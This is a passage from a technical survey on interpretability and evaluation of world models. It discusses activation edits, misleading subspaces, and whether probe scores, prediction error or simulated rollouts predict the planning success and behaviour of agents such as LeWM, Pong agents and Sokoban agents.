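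Comparing edited states with natural ones also helps. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits changed the length of a language model's activations by no more than 10 per cent, within the range of natural variation. Its stronger evidence against general disruption is that edits at different token positions disturbed the activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position had the expected effect.

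### Effects through an unrelated pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how even a small edit, swapping a value along a single direction, can mislead a researcher. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is $+1$ if a box is on the left and $-1$ if it is on the right, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal operation, but the agent would turn left if it became 1.

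Take the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$. A probe along $v$ reads the box's position perfectly. Swapping its value from a "left" state into a "right" state gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt 2\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The agent now turns left because the edit switched on the second coordinate, which the box never affects. The turn could be mistaken for proof that the agent uses the box's position. Edits along random directions would not reliably expose that mistake, because few of them would change the second coordinate as much.

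Replacing the whole state does expose it, because the state changes from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and the agent's action stays the same. Another check is to delete the part of $v$ that doesn't affect later layers, then repeat the swap. Here that leaves only the second coordinate, which is 0 in both states, so the swap changes nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in a language model that had to choose between two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the layer's entire activation gave −8 per cent on the same scale. The comparison isn't decisive, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than the whole swap. They validated it by tracing how other parts of the model write and read it, which is stronger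 evidence than the final output alone.

Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can be meaningful, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a real network nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on behavior, since the search can find dormant pathways. The Sokoban probes were trained only to predict, and edits made with them changed whole routes consistently, so an accidental pathway is less likely there.

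### Copies that hide an effect

An agent may use information even if editing it has no effect. If a network stores a fact twice and acts whenever either copy is present, deleting one copy won't change its behavior. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found a related problem in language models. Disabling one attention layer increased the effect of another, which partly made up for the loss. The paper therefore recommends measuring what changes downstream as well as the final output.

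A researcher can find backup components by disabling the main ones and then testing the others again. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a method of this kind for finding components whose removal matters more once the main ones are gone. Adding information can also work where deleting it fails, because if either of two copies of a fact is enough to trigger an action, writing the fact into one of them should trigger it.

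A recurrent agent can also use its observations to restore information that an edit removed. A Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so it can rebuild a plan that a researcher has erased, which is probably why edits had to continue for several steps. An agent can't restore its memory of an object this way while the object is out of view, so if it has only one copy of that memory, a single edit should last until the object comes back into view.

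## How well the readouts predict planning success and behaviour

An agent can use the information that a readout finds and still act no better when the readout's score improves. To test whether better scores go with better agents, researchers compare how well models with different scores act. Most of these studies use LeWM or close variants, with 15 to 18 million parameters, on four short simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), moving between two rooms through a door (TwoRoom), moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube), and steering a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Their results may not carry over to larger models or to agents with a learned policy.

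### Probe scores and planning geometry

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* compares four versions of LeWM on PushT that differ only in the extra heads used during training. One version has an inverse head, which predicts the action that led from one embedding to the next. DA-LeWM adds a second head, which predicts the demonstrated action from the current embedding and the goal's embedding. A third version also has heads for rough stand-ins for reward and value. The researchers discard all the heads before planning, so every version plans the same way.

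| Version | Linear probe for the state, $R^2$ | Rank correlation of plans | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| With inverse head | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| With all heads | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

Probes for actions were no more informative. For each quantity, the four versions' probe scores differed by no more than 0.03, while their success rates ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. The probes did identify a fifth version whose embeddings had collapsed, which succeeded in only 2 per cent of episodes.

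These models had trained for only one epoch, with one run per version. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM reached 98.7 per cent, compared with a published 96 per cent for LeWM. Much of the large difference after one epoch may therefore reflect how quickly each version learned to support planning.

The probes didn't detect the difference because LeWM's planner scores action sequences by squared latent distance to the goal, without using a probe. It uses the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the smallest distance, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. Success therefore depends on the geometry of the latent space as well as its information content.

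The geometry of an embedding space can change without affecting what a linear probe can recover from it. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms every embedding $z$ into $Az$, replacing the probe's weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ gives exactly the same predictions. But the planner's distance to the goal embedding $z_g$ changes from $\lVert z - z_g \rVert$ to $\lVert A(z - z_g) \rVert$, which can change how it ranks plans.

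Suppose an embedding contains the block's position and ten times the pusher's position, and only the block matters for the task. Plan A leaves the block 1 centimeter from its target and the pusher 2 centimeters from its goal position, so its squared distance from the goal embedding is $1^2 + 20^2 = 401$. Plan B leaves the block 5 centimeters from its target and the pusher at its goal position, so its squared distance is 25. The planner chooses B, even though a linear probe could recover the block's position perfectly.

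*Decision-Metric Alignment* gives conditions under which the ranking is safe. Let $c$ be the true distance from the goal at the end of a plan and $\hat c$ the latent distance. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted final embedding is off by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\mu c - \epsilon \;\le\; \hat c \;\le\; L c + \epsilon.$$

Plan $i$ is certain to rank ahead of plan $j$ if $\mu c_j > L c_i + 2\epsilon$. For example, with $\mu = 1$, $L = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a plan that ends 2 units from the goal is certain to rank ahead only of plans that end more than 7 units away. A high probe score doesn't limit the ratio $L/\mu$.

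The table's third column shows directly how well the latent distance ranks plans. For each of 30 pairs of a start and a goal, the researchers ran 64 random plans in both the model and the simulator and computed the rank correlation between the latent and true distances. The extra heads raised this correlation from 0.28 to about 0.41. But the three versions with nearly equal correlations had success rates from 64 to 93 per cent, so the correlation explains only part of the difference in success. Among the 30 best plans at the end of the search, it was close to zero for every version.

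Better latent geometry doesn't always raise success rates, either. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) added several training losses to LeWM to make its latent distances follow physical differences. On Reacher, latent distances put physical states in the wrong order in 33.5 per cent of comparisons, down from 47.6 per cent, but success stayed at about 82 per cent.

A probe can also miss a problem with the planner's input images. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented LeWM for TwoRoom and first tested planning in a simplified rendering of the rooms. The planner did worse than random actions, even though a linear probe for position had an $R^2$ of 0.99 on images from the original environment. In latent space, the simplified images were about 25 times further from the training images than the training images were from each other.

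### One-step prediction error

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report that when they removed LeWM's regulariser and let the model collapse, its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning success also fell on every task. It is harder to tell whether prediction error can rank models that have not collapsed by planning success.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained released LeWM models for five more epochs, with three random seeds per task. To measure error in physical units, they trained a decoder on the embeddings of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted embeddings.

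On PushT, the first epoch reduced the one-step error by 32 per cent and raised success from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. The next four epochs reduced the error by another 11 per cent, but success ended at 94.7 per cent. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

Cheung and He checked whether the task had become too easy by measuring success from starting positions that were rare in the training data. The success rate rose from 80 per cent to 89 per cent after the first epoch and ended at 88 per cent. It did not improve further as error fell, although there was still room for improvement.

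The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single evaluation of 50 episodes can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 4 to 7 percentage points. The later epochs would have added only about one point even if success had kept rising with falling error at the first epoch's rate. TwoRoom provides a better test, because its error fell by 93 per cent and its success rate started at roughly 85 per cent. Success there changed by −0.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval −4.2 to 3.1).

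On Cube, the same unmodified model succeeded in 58 to 84 per cent of episodes, depending on the random seed used in planning. A study that compares two models with one evaluation each could therefore show a large difference where none exists.

On TwoRoom, Singh found that the relationship depended on how far away the goal was. The table compares three models on the same 50 episodes per condition. A model that predicts that nothing moves would get an error of 1.

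| Model | One-step error | Frames of context | Goal 25 steps ahead | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 1 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released LeWM | 0.410 | 3 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 3 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose as the error fell for nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models often moved too far and ended an average of 117 and 123 units from the goal, compared with 111 for random actions.

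Something other than accuracy could explain this result, because the least accurate model was also the only one given a single frame of context, and each model was trained only once. The result still shows that the model with the lowest one-step error can be a bad choice for distant goals.

### Errors that change the choice of plan

Prediction error can mislead because a planner only needs to know which plan is better. Min and colleagues separate errors that all plans share from errors that differ between them. For $K$ plans from the same starting state, let $p_j$ be the predicted final embedding of plan $j$ and $z_j$ the embedding of its real outcome, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar z$. Then

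$$
\frac1K\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2
= \underbrace{\lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2}_{\text{shared error}}
+ \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_j \lVert (p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2}_{\text{plan-specific error}}.
$$

For example, suppose the goal is at $(0,0)$ and two plans actually end at $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$. One model predicts $(1,10)$ and $(3,10)$. Its squared error is 100, but the error is the same for both plans, so it still ranks them correctly. Another model predicts $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$, which reverses the ranking even though its squared error is only 4, because all of that error is plan-specific. Shared error can also change the ranking. A model that predicts $(-2,0)$ and $(0,0)$ has the same error for both plans but ranks the worse plan first.

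Min and colleagues tested four model families, including DreamerV3 and DINO-WM, on the four tasks. They used the real outcomes to correct either the shared or the plan-specific error, then measured how well the corrected predictions ranked 300 plans. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting the plan-specific error led to better rankings and better selected plans than correcting the shared error, although it left more total error. In a separate test of LeWM on PushT and Reacher, correcting the shared error helped more. So the size of an error component doesn't show how much it affects planning, and neither component always matters more.

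Comparing how well plans are ranked by the embeddings of their predicted and real outcomes helps locate where planning goes wrong. If the real outcomes' embeddings rank the plans badly, the problem is in the representation or the way the planner measures distance. If those embeddings rank the plans well but the predicted ones don't, the problem is in the dynamics. For LeWM on Reacher, the rank correlation with the true physical error was 0.464 with predicted outcomes and 0.975 with real ones. On PushT, the corresponding figures were 0.193 and 0.631. On Cube, the correlation was near zero in both cases for all five model families tested.

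Zeng and colleagues give an example of each failure in LeWM on Cube. In one episode, the chosen plan left the cube 10 centimeters from its target, while another plan would have left it 1.5 centimeters away. The embeddings of the real outcomes gave the worse plan the lower cost (207 against 345), so better predictions would not have helped. In another episode, the embeddings of the real outcomes gave the better plan the lower cost (81 against 227), but the predicted costs were 55 for the better plan and 3 for the worse one.

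Despite the near-zero correlation on Cube, LeWM succeeded at the task 70 per cent of the time in tests by Zeng and colleagues, while random actions succeed about 48 per cent of the time. Min and colleagues compared plans proposed by LeWM's own search, which may be harder to rank than randomly selected plans.

Min and colleagues trained LeWM's predictor with several new losses to reduce plan-specific error. One of them reduced the normalized error on Reacher by 8.4 per cent, but success changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest gain, but the result shows that a better diagnostic score can't replace testing the planner.

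### Multi-step error on LunarLander

Planners use multi-step predictions, so measuring error over many steps might solve the problem. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) tested this with a recurrent state-space model trained on 872 human-played episodes of LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. At each step, a planner used the model to search for the best 25-step action sequence. They saved a checkpoint every five epochs and measured how well the planner did with each.

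In several training runs, planning improved, peaked and then collapsed while the validation loss kept falling. In 10 runs from a set of 12, the open-loop error in predicted total reward also kept falling as planning collapsed. The other two runs used scripted data, and planning had never worked well in them.

Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 summaries of offline measurements on 17 runs. None passed a test that corrected for the number of summaries tried. The best candidate, the trend in open-loop reward error, had an absolute rank correlation of 0.82 with one planning outcome, but on 12 new runs its correlations with the two planning outcomes were −0.17 and −0.09. With only 17 runs, a summary needed a correlation of roughly 0.76 to 0.88 to pass, so the screen could have missed a moderately useful predictor.

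In earlier drafts, they claimed success for their own measure, which is based on how much of the predicted reward depends on parts of the state that observations can reveal. Its correlation with planning performance was −0.71 in the first run they studied but ranged up to 0.79 in other runs, and they withdrew the claim. Even the same seed and settings led to collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another.

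One likely reason for the failure is that offline measurements start from recorded states, while the planner's actions can lead to other states. Rare events also strongly affect the score in this game. A crash carries a 100-point penalty, but the models predicted a penalty of only 7 to 10 points for a crash 25 steps ahead. Models from healthy runs also underestimated the penalty, so this doesn't explain why only some runs collapsed.

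### A test that rules out bad models

Some readouts can still identify models that have no chance of working. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a pushing task with several small objects. LeWM succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials on this task, compared with about 98 per cent on PushT.

Here probing did reveal the problem, as a nonlinear probe located the pusher with an average error of 163 pixels, about the same as always guessing its average position. Random actions changed only 0.37 per cent of the image per prediction step, so the model could predict well while ignoring everything that moved. Adding an inverse head like DA-LeWM's, applied to both real and predicted embeddings, reduced the probe's error to 8.5 pixels and raised success to 35 per cent.

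Strohm and colleagues also propose a test that needs neither labels nor a simulator. They give the model 32 random actions from the same state and compute

$$
\text{action sensitivity} = \frac{\text{variance of the predicted embeddings across actions}}{\text{mean squared distance from the current embedding}}.
$$

A model that ignores its actions scores 0 on this test. The researchers trained 28 configurations, and every one that scored below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that level, success ranged from 1 to 83 per cent. They call the test "a gate on plannability, not a ranking of planners". The threshold comes from these configurations, so it may need adjusting for other models and tasks.

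Probes showed the same asymmetry in the PushT comparison. A planner needs embeddings that encode the position of the object it has to move, but encoding that position isn't enough for planning to succeed.

### Strong Pong agents with weak world models

A successful agent can have a world model that fails as a simulator. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn partly from imagined experience. They froze each agent's final world model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

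| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Lu and colleagues repeated the test for four of the agents on 26 Atari games, and the new policies scored lower in 22 to 26 of them, depending on the agent. Each agent came from a single training run, and DreamerV3 was not strong at Pong to begin with.

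Rollouts were visually consistent when an agent's original policy chose the actions, but under a policy trained separately in the real game, balls and paddles disappeared and the ball bounced off nothing. A researcher who inspected only rollouts from the original policy could have missed these faults.

One explanation is that the model doesn't need to be accurate everywhere while the agent is still learning, because new real experience keeps correcting it near the situations the current policy reaches. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent pattern, so the explanation applies to only some of the agents. The result fits Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's finding that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 can earn high rewards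 without consistent rollouts.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Predicting an agent's behavior is a different problem from predicting its success, since a bad agent can be perfectly predictable. An early comparison of methods comes from Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four agents on Sokoban:

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Inner state given to the predictor |
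|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned world model | The most visited imagined sequence |
| Thinker | Learned planning in a world model | All imagined sequences and a summary of the search |
| DRC | A recurrent network with no explicit planning | Memory at every internal tick |
| IMPALA | A feedforward network that shows no sign of planning | The last convolutional layer |

A separate network then had to predict either all of the agent's next five actions or whether the agent would step on a marked square within five steps. The mark had no effect on the game. A baseline network received only the current state and action.

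MuZero's imagined sequence raised the accuracy of action prediction from 40 to 87 per cent, and Thinker's plans helped about as much. Both also improved predictions about the marked square. The inner states of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved action prediction but did not help with the marked square, probably because those agents did not need to represent it.

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also tried simulation. They trained a world model alongside each agent, let the agent act inside it for five steps, and gave the resulting sequence to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was almost perfect and the agents always chose their most likely action.

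They then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the world model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with no action, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. These changes generally reduced the accuracy of action prediction less when it used the explicit planners' plans than when it used simulation. A planner can still follow a plan based on bad predictions, whereas an agent placed in a bad simulation may encounter states it has never seen and behave differently. Neither approach was consistently better for the marked square, because a faulty model often failed to predict whether the agent would reach it.

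Some of the difference between the methods could come from the agents, because Chung and colleagues read plans from MuZero and Thinker but ran extra simulations only for DRC and IMPALA. They also couldn't tell whether DRC's memory contained a plan or just a more convenient description of the board. Bush and colleagues later decoded plans from a DRC agent and found that editing them changed its route.

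More recent work applies simulation to robots, usually to predict how often a policy will succeed. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 18 robot policies in learned video models and compared the outcomes with 20 real trials of each policy. The model trained on the robot's autonomous play closely matched the real mix of outcomes. When policies behaved in ways that were rare in the training data, the other models drifted toward familiar outcomes or produced unrealistic motion. Some rollouts showed successes that did not happen in reality, which would make a weak policy look better than it is. The drift resembles what Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer-type agents.

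*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 between simulated and real success for three video world models. The correlations come from pooled results for only three policies, and each world model comes from one training seed, so they are weak evidence of how reliably such a simulation would rank a new policy.
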